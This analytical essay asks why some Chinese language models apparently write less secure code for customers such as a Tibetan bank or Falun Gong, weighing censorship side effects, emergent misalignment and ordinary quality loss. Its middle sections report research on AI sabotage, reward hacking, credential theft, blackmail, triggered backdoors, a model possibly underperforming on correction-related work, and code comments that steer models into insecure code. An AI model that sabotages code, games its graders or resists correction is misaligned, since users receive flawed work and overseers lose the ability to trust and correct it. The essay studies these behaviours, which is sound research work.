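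Arbabi and Kerschbaum also tested whether the behaviour can spread from one model to another. They fine-tuned a small Llama model from Meta on answers from DeepSeek's copy of R1, mixed in varying proportions with answers from Anthropic's Claude. The more DeepSeek answers in the mixture, the further the Llama model's answers on Chinese topics moved away from those of other models, and they could detect the change after a single pass through the data. CrowdStrike had found that a Llama model trained on R1's answers reacted to the same triggers as R1, often more strongly. We would expect CrowdStrike's result if censorship passes between models this easily and worse code is a side effect of censorship.

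Newer models may refuse less and shape their answers more. In his work on detection, Frank compared generations of small Qwen models on 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused a quarter of them. The two Qwen3.5 models, from February 2026, refused none, and an LLM judge gave their answers the highest possible score for following the Communist Party's line. Training a model to answer sensitive questions in an approved way teaches it an option between refusing and helping. These results don't show that this option includes insecure code, but it makes the leak easier to imagine.

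### American customers and Kimi

The side-effect explanation works best for Falun Gong, the Uyghurs, Tibet and Hong Kong's democracy movement. It is weaker for "US defense contractor" and "US federal agency", which produced the most widely reported results from Hirundo and Booz Allen. The American government isn't a censored topic in China, and Liu and colleagues found that a foreign setting led to no more refusals than a fictional one.

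Booz Allen's paired requests make the problem worse. The pairs involved work for American agencies, and the company concludes that the models object to working against China rather than to working with the US government in general. If that is right, a prompt that mentions only a federal agency should activate little tendency to refuse that could leak into Qwen3-Coder's code, yet the model's vulnerability score rose by 130%.

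A defender of the side-effect explanation could argue that a rule against military work, like the one MiniMax M2.5 quoted, might make a model hold back when helping a defence contractor. But Hirundo compared an American defence contractor with a Chinese one, and a general rule against military work should affect both. The defender would have to add that training taught Qwen3-Coder to treat foreign armed forces as a threat to China's national security. If so, the model should also refuse American contractors more often than Chinese ones, which would be easy to check. CrowdStrike's September results are less of a problem for this explanation, since a model that only avoids censored topics has no reason to write worse code for Americans.

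Kimi K2.5 looks like a different kind of counterexample. It refused politically sensitive requests, but its code for the federal agency was no worse than its code for an unnamed customer. Booz Allen calls it "the lone exception for code quality" and says the model refused as often as the others, which is hard to reconcile with the wide range of refusal rates in the chart.

The contrast is weak because the two findings involve different prompts. Kimi refused requests about Falun Gong and Chinese democracy, while its code score is for an American agency. A model that avoids only censored topics should behave this way. Kimi's result would count against the side-effect explanation only if Kimi wrote equally secure code for Falun Gong when it didn't refuse, and Booz Allen hasn't published that figure. However, explaining Kimi's result this way makes Qwen3-Coder's result harder to understand.

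Another approach is to check whether the models that censor most also have the largest code gaps. Frank tested 46 models on 32 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics and 32 matching prompts about Western events, then calculated how much more often each model censored the Chinese ones. The table shows his results beside Booz Allen's.

| Developer | Extra censorship of Chinese topics (Frank) | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency (Booz Allen) |
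|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | +74 points (Qwen3-8B) | +130% (Qwen3-Coder) |
| DeepSeek | +10 to +20 points (V3.1) | +5% (V4-Pro) |
| Moonshot | +9 points (Kimi K2) | 0% (Kimi K2.5) |
| MiniMax | 0 points | +20% (M2.5) |
| Anthropic | 0 points (Claude Haiku and Sonnet) | −18% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Alibaba comes first in both columns, and MiniMax is the only developer whose rank clearly differs between them. But the columns cover different model versions and only five developers, and an earlier DeepSeek version, V3-0324, scored −3 points. Frank also found that such scores can be unstable. In a first round with only eight prompts, Kimi K2 had scored +88 and MiniMax +61. The table is little more than a reason to test censorship and code security in the same models.

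### Evidence for half-hearted help

The explanation depends on whether models sometimes neither refuse nor help fully, but do something in between. Researchers have found something like this in written answers from both Chinese and Western models.

The clearest experiment is in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers trained models so that a probe, a small program that detects a particular signal in a model's activations, would no longer detect harmful behaviour. The models rarely learned to refuse openly, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses in the versions the researchers selected. Many responses were disrupted text, and some were "pseudo-compliance", which looks like an answer but contains no usable instructions. Training against harmful answers can therefore produce bad help instead of refusals. However, this experiment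 used harmful requests and text outputs, and a missing login check in a program is a much subtler failure than instructions nobody could follow.

Partial help also occurs in models that researchers haven't altered. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts about several countries. It counted answers that mixed objections with help as partial refusals, such as "I don't endorse this, but you could try the following". The share of partial refusals ranged from 3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 63% of the prompts outright, to 22% for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers.

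That last model is the smaller one that CrowdStrike tested. DeepSeek made it from Llama 3.3 70B, which Yadav and colleagues also tested, so their results give a rough before-and-after comparison. After DeepSeek's training, outright refusals fell from 32% to 26% and partial ones rose from 9% to 22%, as we would expect if training on R1's answers had made Llama more likely to give only partial help. However, the pattern reversed with milder prompts that only asked whether the model could answer questions about a topic. Partial refusals were then 20% for the original Llama and under 7% for DeepSeek's version.

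Other studies suggest that the middle case is too rare to explain the Tibetan gap. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models complied with harmful requests fully 17% of the time and partially only 4% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that deflections and heavily hedged help made up 23% of the Chinese models' answers to political requests in Chinese, but only 2% in English, the language of CrowdStrike's example prompts and Booz Allen's published results. Under the assumptions above, about one program in five would have to be half-hearted to account for the gap, far more than if half-hearted code were as rare as half-hearted political advice in English.

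These studies show that the middle case exists, but none of them measured the security of code, so they don't show that it affects programs. CrowdStrike could test for that effect with the data it already has. It sent each prompt five times, so some prompts about Falun Gong must have produced both refusals and programs. If the tendency to refuse degrades the code, programs from those prompts should have more flaws than programs from prompts the model never refused, after adjusting for how hard each task is without a trigger.

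For a cleaner test, researchers could try to create the side effect from scratch. They could take a model that treats all customers alike and train it to refuse political questions about an invented region, with no code in the training data. They could then ask it to write software for a bank in that region. If the vulnerability rate rose for that bank but not for a bank in another invented place, this would show that censorship training alone can make code less secure.

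## The case for emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike suspects that the flaws in DeepSeek-R1's code for a Tibetan bank reflect something closer to hostility than neglect, and points to emergent misalignment as a possible cause. The flaws would be a kind of neglect if censorship training had only made the model reluctant to help.

The idea of emergent misalignment comes from experiments in which researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also became malicious in conversation. CrowdStrike's hypothesis depends on the reverse effect, in which training on politics leads to insecure code.

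### Four steps from politics to code

CrowdStrike sets out its hypothesis in a few sentences and didn't test it. It has four steps:

1. Political training taught DeepSeek-R1 to associate names such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with something bad.
2. A name in the system prompt activates this association, even though it has nothing to do with the coding task.
3. The association makes the model "behave negatively" in general.
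4. In a coding task, negative behaviour means insecure code.

There is some evidence for the first step. Qwen3-Coder called Falun Gong an illegal cult in one of Booz Allen's tests, and newer Qwen models follow the Communist Party's line on political questions. But the step is more plausible for some triggers than for others. Beijing condemns Falun Gong itself, whereas it regards Tibet as part of China and objects to separatists, not to Tibetan banks. A model that had absorbed the official view should therefore write much worse code for Falun Gong than for a Tibetan bank. Checking this would require the vulnerability rate for Falun Gong, which is unpublished.

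The Islamic State has the highest published vulnerability rate and fits the hypothesis best, because almost everything written about it is negative. But writing about it is negative in any language, so if the hypothesis is right, Western models should write worse code for it too.

### Insecure code and bad values

Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the original experiment in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers had no comments or explanations. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also lets everyone on the computer change the copy.

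The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. More surprisingly, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time when researchers asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to take. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

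The researchers then varied the training to find out what caused this. Training on secure code didn't have the same effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the answers. A programmer who slips a flaw into a stranger's software seems malicious, but one who writes the same flaw for a security teacher is just being helpful.

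The teaching experiment also suggests that models can represent flaws as flaws. The code was the same in both cases, so training could only have had different results if the model represented the code, in some form, as bad for an unsuspecting user. This doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 does so when it writes code for a Tibetan bank, but it makes the idea less far-fetched.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. It did what users asked but didn't become broadly malicious, while the model trained on insecure code usually kept refusing harmful requests. A model can therefore be malicious and still refuse requests. This helps CrowdStrike's hypothesis, because DeepSeek-R1 refused nearly half of the coding requests for Falun Gong.

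Another version of the experiment is even closer to the Tibetan case. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, and the model then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, points out in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, that much of the training data could be harmless in such a case.

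However, the researchers created their trigger on purpose, while CrowdStrike's hypothesis requires ordinary political training to have made "Tibet" a trigger by accident.

### A character the model already knows

Training a model on a few thousand pieces of bad code can make it praise tyranny. The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, because its training text contains many kinds of people. Later training makes it behave as a helpful assistant. If it is then trained on answers that look like the work of someone malicious, the easiest way for it to fit them may be to shift towards a malicious character it can already imitate, and such a character would probably also praise tyranny. Anthropic has proposed a broader theory along these lines, the "persona selection model", to explain why AI assistants behave like humans.

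Several teams found evidence for this inside models in 2025. Betley and colleagues describe a study by Wang and others that used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. Training on insecure code strengthened a feature the team called a "toxic persona", which became active even on requests unrelated to code. Chen and others found "persona vectors", directions in the activations that correspond to character traits, and could raise or lower misalignment by adding or subtracting them. Soligo and others identified a single misalignment direction and reduced the bad behaviour by removing it.

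If one feature underlies both insecure code and malicious conversation, anything that activates it, including a hated name, could make the model's code worse. This is the best theoretical argument for CrowdStrike's hypothesis. But a shared feature doesn't guarantee this effect, since the model might learn that bad code suggests a bad character without learning that such a character writes bad code.

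Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide more recent evidence that characters matter. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could misbehave, for example by sabotaging cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model partly drops the character built by its safety training and falls back on what it learned from its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about those scenarios.

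So changing one name in a prompt can make a model behave worse, as CrowdStrike's hypothesis requires. But Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name, which indicates who the model is supposed to be, whereas the customer's name indicates only who it is working for.

### Doubts about the original effect

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead interprets the same results as an erosion of safety training. On this view, a model can already produce malicious answers, but safety training normally filters them out. Training on insecure code weakens the filter without creating or selecting a new character.

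Two of Betley and colleagues' results count against this. The model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not become malicious in general, as it should have if a weak filter were enough. The researchers also trained a base model on insecure code. It had been pretrained but not trained further to be a safe assistant, so it had no such filter to lose, but it still gave misaligned answers at a high rate.

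The base model's result is also difficult to interpret because the model answered every question with code. To get usable answers, the researchers had to rewrite their questions as parts of a web application, which made it hard to tell insecure code from malicious opinions. One answer, a script that displayed the message "join my cult", could count as either. The researchers raised their threshold for coherent answers and checked the remaining ones by hand, but they warn against relying on the exact rates.

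A similar doubt applies to the main experiment, because a model damaged by training might say strange things without having become malicious. The researchers used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm and coherence, and excluded the incoherent ones, so damage is a poor explanation for the 20% figure. But when Wang and others later trained models on human-written rather than synthetic incorrect answers, the misalignment was strongly associated with incoherence.

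The effect is also weak in some models. It was nearly absent in the less capable models that Betley and colleagues tested, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an older relative of Qwen3-Coder, gave misaligned answers to only a few per cent of the standard questions. But the rate depends on the training data. Turner and others trained open-weight models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, and reached misalignment rates of up to 40%. Another team produced the effect in reasoning models previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Chinese open-weight models can therefore show the effect too.

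Emergent misalignment is a real effect, but researchers disagree about its cause, and that disagreement matters for CrowdStrike's hypothesis. A name in a prompt could plausibly bring out a different character in the model, but it can't erase safety training. At most, it could create a situation that the training never covered. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such gaps were largely responsible for the misbehaviour of Claude 4, whose safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats.

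### From bad values to bad code

Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and the models developed bad values. There is also some evidence that bad values lead models to write insecure code, but it is less direct.

The best-known example comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking In Production RL*, which Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published in November 2025. Reward hacking means getting a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task properly, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging AI safety research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his blog post *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that one model deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its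 own misalignment.

This is close to the behaviour that CrowdStrike suspects. The model received an ordinary coding request, could have done it well, and wrote something worse because of a motive it had acquired in training. But its training had been in cheating at programming, so the bad habit didn't have to spread from another subject to code. The sabotage also had a purpose, because a good detector might have caught the model. The benefit to a model of leaving a security flaw in a Tibetan bank's payment page is less clear.

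A follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), weakens the comparison. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model stole credentials and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. But it behaved well when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research. A model like this would have no reason to write worse code for Tibetans unless it expected a better score for it.

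Anthropic (2026) also looked for such behaviour in models from six developers, including DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and its case studies include models that sabotaged code. The simulations were designed to bring out misconduct. They show that current models can sabotage software for reasons of their own, but not that a customer's name would be enough to make them do so.

Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, offers only an anecdote. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 for help with an experiment to make a model believe that it should accept correction by humans, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let a model refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The experiment then failed for that belief and worked for the others. Lundqvist thinks this suggests that Claude underperforms on tasks it dislikes. Claude said that it had probably copied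 a common phrase, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

These examples make the fourth step of CrowdStrike's hypothesis plausible, because they show that a model with bad motives can express them in code. They provide little evidence about whether political training produces such motives.

### Does political training look malicious?

Betley and colleagues' experiment with security teachers suggests a problem with the third step. Training on insecure code caused broad misalignment only when the model seemed to be betraying the user. A malicious character might say that Falun Gong is an illegal cult, but so might a loyal official or a cautious employee. Training a model on such answers might make it more obedient to the Chinese government without making it malicious.

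A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that censorship requires the model to mislead its users. An evasive or false answer to an honest question about a massacre is bad advice, and bad advice on medicine or finance was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Whether censorship has the same effect may depend on whether the model represents the approved version of events as false. If it doesn't, it learns the approved answers like any other facts, not as examples of deceiving users.

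The amount of training matters too. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang and others found that at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code for emergent misalignment to appear, and that a little further training on good examples reduced it. Political answers must be a small part of DeepSeek's training, and most of the rest teaches the model to be useful, including at programming, so it would be surprising if the political answers made R1 malicious in general.

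The experiment with the trigger suggests that a model can limit its bad behaviour to prompts that contain a particular cue. Hostile answers might make up a tiny share of all the training data but most of the examples about Falun Gong. Good examples that never mention the group might then leave the hostility intact, much as safety training failed to remove the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*.

The size of the effect doesn't rule this out. Suppose that DeepSeek-R1 writes some programs for the Tibetan control system in a bad character, that 80% of these are insecure, like the code of the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and that the rest have the usual rate of 19%. If *b* is the share of programs in the bad character, then

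*b* × (80 − 19) = 8.2,

so *b* is about 0.13. That is lower than the 20% of misaligned answers from GPT-4o and higher than the few per cent from Qwen2.5-Coder. The comparison is rough, since both of those models had been trained on nothing but insecure code just beforehand.

### How far training in values spreads

Political training can affect the code a model writes for a payment page only if what the model learns about one subject carries over to a very different task. Anthropic has published two accounts of how well good values carry over.

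To stop Claude from misbehaving in their fictional scenarios, Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation. This only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data it fell to about 1%. Even then, the model did no better on separate audits of its behaviour.

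Other training generalized more widely. The researchers wrote conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were less like the test, but training on a much smaller set of them improved test results just as much and also improved audit results. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about good AIs reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%.

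Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also began with training that barely generalized and had to search for a method that worked better.

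If the same is true of political training, the form of the training matters a lot. A developer could pass the tests in the Chinese standard by training on examples of refusals and approved answers. These resemble the examples of resisting temptation, which hardly changed behavior outside the test. Long articles that explain why a group is dangerous are more like the documents about Claude's principles, and might well affect how a model treats the group in other tasks.

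Chinese state media publish many such articles, and a model could learn from them in pretraining without anyone at DeepSeek adding a political step to its training. But Western models should then show a weaker version of the same effect, as they should if poisoned public code were the cause.

Betley and colleagues' results are an objection to using Anthropic's results in this way, because their 6,000 examples were as narrow as any and the effect still spread to almost everything. This may be because many characters would resist a particular temptation but few would secretly sabotage a stranger's code, so the insecure code is stronger evidence of the character behind it. By that reasoning, the effects of political training would spread only if the training examples were also strong evidence of a hostile character.

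### The missing experiment

CrowdStrike cites the research on emergent misalignment but no experiment that tests whether political training affects the security of a model's code. Betley and colleagues didn't test this either, since they graded code security only for models they had trained on code.

A suitable experiment would extend the test of refusal training on an invented region. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on hostile articles and answers about an invented people, with no code and no refusals. A second copy would learn only to refuse questions about them, and a third would learn neutral facts about them. All three would then write the same software for two banks, one run by that people and one by another invented people.

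If CrowdStrike's hypothesis is right, the first copy will write less secure code for the people it learned to condemn. If only the second copy does so, refusal training is a better explanation. If the third does too, just learning about a customer may be enough to affect the code.

The researchers should also vary the hostile material. One version could contain honest but harsh criticism, and another claims that the model has good reason to think are false. If only the false claims led to insecure code, this would support the idea that deceiving users causes the damage.

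A simpler test requires no training. Anyone can put "for a financial institution based in Tibet" in DeepSeek-R1's system prompt and ask Betley and colleagues' eight questions. If the trigger brings out a generally malicious character, some of the answers should be malicious. It would also help to ask for answers as Python code, because this increased the rate of misaligned answers in the original experiments, even in models that had seemed normal. Even if all the answers were harmless, the model might still be hostile to Tibetans in particular.

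### Hostility and reluctance

A model might leave out a login check because it is reluctant to help or because it is hostile to the customer. The two explanations make different predictions about the model's other behavior.

If a model is reluctant to engage with a sensitive subject, its code should get worse whenever the subject comes up, whoever the customer is. A model that is hostile to a particular group should write worse code for that group and normal code for the group's critics. A model with a generally malicious character would write worse code for both. The table applies these predictions to Falun Gong.

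| Request | Reluctance | Hostility to the group | Malicious character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website for Falun Gong | Worse code or refusal | Worse code | Worse code |
| Website for a newspaper that criticises Falun Gong | Worse code or refusal | Normal code | Worse code |
| Health advice for a Falun Gong member | Vague advice or refusal | Harmful advice | Harmful advice |

CrowdStrike's list of customers includes a cybersecurity company "tracking Chinese hackers" and another "tracking malicious hackers". Both do the same kind of work, but only the first clearly works against China, so a model hostile to China's opponents should write worse code for the first company. The list also has one political setting without a disfavoured customer, "in the context of the South China Sea disputes". The prompt doesn't say whose side the customer is on, so worse code there would suggest reluctance or a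 malicious character. CrowdStrike hasn't published its rates for any of these.

Hostility could explain Qwen3-Coder's results for American customers better than reluctance can. Chinese official writing often treats the American government as an adversary, and a model could have learned to do the same. But hostility doesn't explain the results for DeepSeek-R1, which wrote its most secure code for Americans.

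## The case for ordinary loss of quality

Language models are sensitive to wording, and extra context can make any of them do worse work, so a model could write worse code for a Tibetan bank without being reluctant to help or hostile to anyone. If that is what happened here, the politics is incidental. Researchers saw the effect with Tibet and Falun Gong because they tested those names, and many uncontroversial names might have the same effect.

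CrowdStrike's report allows for this possibility. The company says it concentrated on political biases, which were fairly easy to anticipate, and that other models may react to their own triggers.

An odd detail in the prompt might distract the model or lead it to reproduce poor code from its training data. The context might make a quick, careless solution look acceptable. Or the problem might be in the software that runs the model and have nothing to do with the prompt.

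### Distraction

In a classic 2023 experiment, Shi and others showed that irrelevant information makes language models substantially worse at arithmetic problems. Newer models are much less affected on average. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026). The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark. DeepSeek V4-Pro's accuracy changed by 0.2 points on three benchmarks but fell by 5.9 points on the fourth, a test of factual recall.

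Results on individual questions changed more than these averages suggest. With nonsense in the prompt, models missed some questions they usually answered correctly and correctly answered others they usually missed. On one benchmark, Mistral Large 3 lost an average of 53 points on the tenth of questions where its score fell most. Ten tokens of nonsense, roughly the length of "for a financial institution based in Tibet", were enough to cause some of these changes. The questions affected in one model were almost unrelated to those affected in another. The later stages of training, which turn a model into an assistant, made both Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 less stable.

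CrowdStrike's five runs per prompt don't average this instability out, because a phrase that makes one task harder does so on every run. But over 50 tasks, most of the changes should cancel. Suppose that mentioning Tibet shifts the vulnerability rate by 20 points on ten of the tasks, and that each of the ten is as likely to improve as to get worse. The average over all 50 would typically move by

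20 × √10 / 50 ≈ 1.3

percentage points. That adds a little noise to the comparison, but it is far short of the 8.2-point gap.

Distractors reduce accuracy more when they look relevant. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, each with and without a passage that sounded useful but didn't affect the answer. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason before answering lost as much as the others. The models also tended to rate the problems as easier with the passage. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that the more a distractor resembled the question, the longer models reasoned and the less accurate they became.

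A customer's location could be a distractor of this sort, since a programmer might reasonably wonder whether a payment system in Tibet needs anything special. A commenter on Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* made roughly this argument. The commenter suggested that if a member of Falun Gong asks for a to-do list app, the model wastes much of its reasoning on whether Falun Gong uses to-do lists differently. A request from the Monty Python film crew might cause the same trouble, the commenter added, but reported no results. The one fragment of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about Falun Gong that CrowdStrike published is about policy concerns, not what the software should do.

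DeepSeek-R1 may be unusually easy to distract. According to *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025), its accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark fell almost to zero when the prompt contained text designed to distract it. However, a passing mention of Tibet is much milder than text written for that purpose.

Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for code in *A.S.E 2.0*. They took 145 tasks from real security flaws in open-source projects, cut out the vulnerable part of each program and asked models to rewrite it. They then checked whether each program worked, and attacked it to see whether it could be exploited. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt raised the share of programs that worked but could be exploited by at most 0.9 percentage points, about a ninth of the Tibetan gap.

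The test may understate the effect of a strange detail, though, because irrelevant code is common in coding prompts and mentions of the Islamic State are not. Naming an industry, which is closer to naming a customer, made no significant difference to flaw rates in Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's tests. Distraction therefore looks too weak to explain the published gaps, unless something about these particular names makes them seem important to the task.

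### Weak code in the training data

When the Washington Post first reported the DeepSeek findings, CrowdStrike's senior vice president Adam Meyers and other experts offered three possible explanations, one of which was uneven training data. According to the article, as quoted by Slashdot, software projects from regions such as Tibet or Xinjiang may be of lower quality, come from less experienced developers or contain deliberate tampering, while American projects may be cleaner. The Decoder said more simply that there are fewer good programming sources for a region like Tibet. A model that has learned to continue text in the style of the preceding text might then write weaker code when the prompt mentions such a place.

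Nobody seems to have tested this. CrowdStrike's own report, two months later, doesn't mention it.

There is good evidence that models copy insecure code in their context. When Yu and colleagues added one insecure example from the same project to the prompt, the share of working but exploitable programs rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the prompt also contained code that showed how to do the job safely. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points. Coding agents, which look through a project's files themselves, wrote working but exploitable code in 61.6% of runs where they had come across an insecure example and in 48.4% of runs where they hadn't.

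An assistant's stored notes about a user can have the same influence. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that notes recording a user's preference for insecure methods led four systems to write less secure code in every language tested. In most cases, the code also passed more functional tests.

In all these experiments, the bad example or habit was in the prompt. The training-data explanation requires a place name to trigger weak code from the model's training data, and it isn't obvious that this data includes weak code labeled with that place. Source files seldom say where the customer is. There can't be much public code for control systems run by the Islamic State, yet code written for that customer has the highest published vulnerability rate. The association might instead come from security reports, if these often describe attacks on Tibetan or Uyghur groups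 next to samples of malicious code.

Ordinary loss of quality explains one result better than reluctance or hostility does. DeepSeek-R1 wrote its most secure code for Americans, which is what we would expect if American projects in its training data were cleaner. But Qwen3-Coder must have learned from much of the same public code, and it wrote worse code for American customers. If training data were the cause, Western models should also show the effect, just as they should if someone had poisoned public code.

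An easy test would be to ask DeepSeek-R1 for the same software for a bank in Lesotho. Like Tibet, Lesotho probably has little public code, but Chinese censors have no reason to care about it. If the code got worse for Lesotho as well as Tibet, uneven training data would be a much better explanation than politics.

### Vague requests and pressure for convenience

People who ask for software usually describe what it should do and don't mention security. The model has to make the code secure without being asked, and several recent studies suggest that small changes in a request can make it stop doing so.

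In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) wrote 165 programming tasks in four versions each, from precise to vague and self-contradictory. The versions were about equally long, and none mentioned security. The researchers also reworded each prompt twice, once with synonyms and different sentence structures, and once with the information reordered. They gave the prompts to ten models, including ones from Alibaba, Moonshot, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and counted flaws only in programs that did what the prompt asked. The table shows the vulnerability rates for some types of flaw in Python, averaged over the models. The last row is a simple average of the rates for all eight types they studied.

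| Type of flaw | Precise prompt | Same prompt, reworded | Vaguest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 12.4% and 13.7% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and unusual cases | 23.1% | 21.1% and 20.9% | 58.6% |
| Use of files, memory and other resources | 18.4% | 23.7% and 22.4% | 34.6% |
| Protection mechanisms such as encryption | 31.9% | 31.3% and 32.2% | 38.0% |
| Calculation | 4.8% | 4.9% and 3.5% | 4.4% |
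| Average of all eight types | 18.6% | 19.2% and 19.2% | 33.8% |

Vague prompts nearly doubled the average rate of flaws, and every model showed the trend. The biggest increases were in flaws that come from not thinking through who is allowed to do what, such as the missing login check in CrowdStrike's Uyghur web application. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved the average by only 0.6 points. But one type of flaw rose by about five points, so a study of only a few types could read too much into an effect of wording. Overall, missing or conflicting information affected the models much more than word choice did.

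Vague tasks alone can't explain the Tibetan result, because CrowdStrike's coding tasks were the same, and so equally vague, for every customer. For vagueness to be the cause, the customer's name would have to create it, perhaps by leaving the model unsure what a Tibetan institution needs.

*Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) also found a link between vagueness and insecure code. More than 56% of the code from each of eight models was vulnerable, and the rate was highest, at 66%, when the requirements were ambiguous.

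Requests for convenience can have an even larger effect. In *Usability as a Weapon*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took tasks that a model had already completed securely and used an automated system to add realistic requirements designed to lead it to an insecure solution. Across four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, requests for extra features led to insecure code 82% to 86% of the time. The rate was 56% to 61% for practical constraints, such as simpler or faster code, and 94% to 98% for requirements that openly put flexibility ahead of security. An attempt counted only if the program still did its job. The system tailored its requirements to the weak points of each task, so these rates show how far deliberate pressure can push a model, not how often an everyday request leads to a flaw.

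Misleading context can lead a model to write insecure code even when nobody asks for it. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed only the names of variables and functions in existing files, to hint at an insecure way of completing the code. Six coding agents, all running the same Qwen model in this comparison, then wrote the intended flaw in 22.5% to 56.0% of cases.

In the control conditions for the Tibetan case, agents wrote the flaw in about 6% to 20% of cases with random names and about 1% to 13% with neutral names. They had never written it with the original names, but the researchers had kept only files that produced no such flaw in ten attempts. An agent that writes the flaw 5% of the time will still pass that check about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so some flaws would have appeared later whatever the names were. This weakens the evidence that even meaningless changes make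 code less secure.

*Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) reports the most extreme figures. It tested ten small open-weight models from both American and Chinese developers. When comments in the surrounding code instructed the models to do something insecure, 77.4% to 92.3% of their programs had a flaw serious enough to count, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on a separate set of ordinary tasks. But those comments were instructions to write insecure code, unlike a contextual detail such as "based in Tibet".

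These studies make part of the ordinary explanation more plausible. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn security as a soft habit, which they stop following as soon as a prompt contains a more explicit goal. If so, almost any nudge could make code less secure without breaking it, and models from every country would be at risk. The studies don't explain why a customer's name would have this effect.

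### Faults in serving

A drop in quality can also come from the machines and software that run a model. In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude had got worse, and some suspected the company was doing it on purpose. Anthropic responded directly to these accusations on its status page, according to a blog post by Willison (2025).

Anthropic's full explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, followed in September 2025 and describes three separate bugs. The first, from 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for very long prompts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until a routine change on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

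The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors appeared in code. The third bug was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely next tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the hardware was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

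Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It took weeks to find the bugs. Its standard tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also varied between platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. This is Anthropic's own account, but it gives dates, causes and fixes in enough detail to be convincing. The users were right that something had changed, but they had no way to tell whether the cause was a bug or a deliberate decision.

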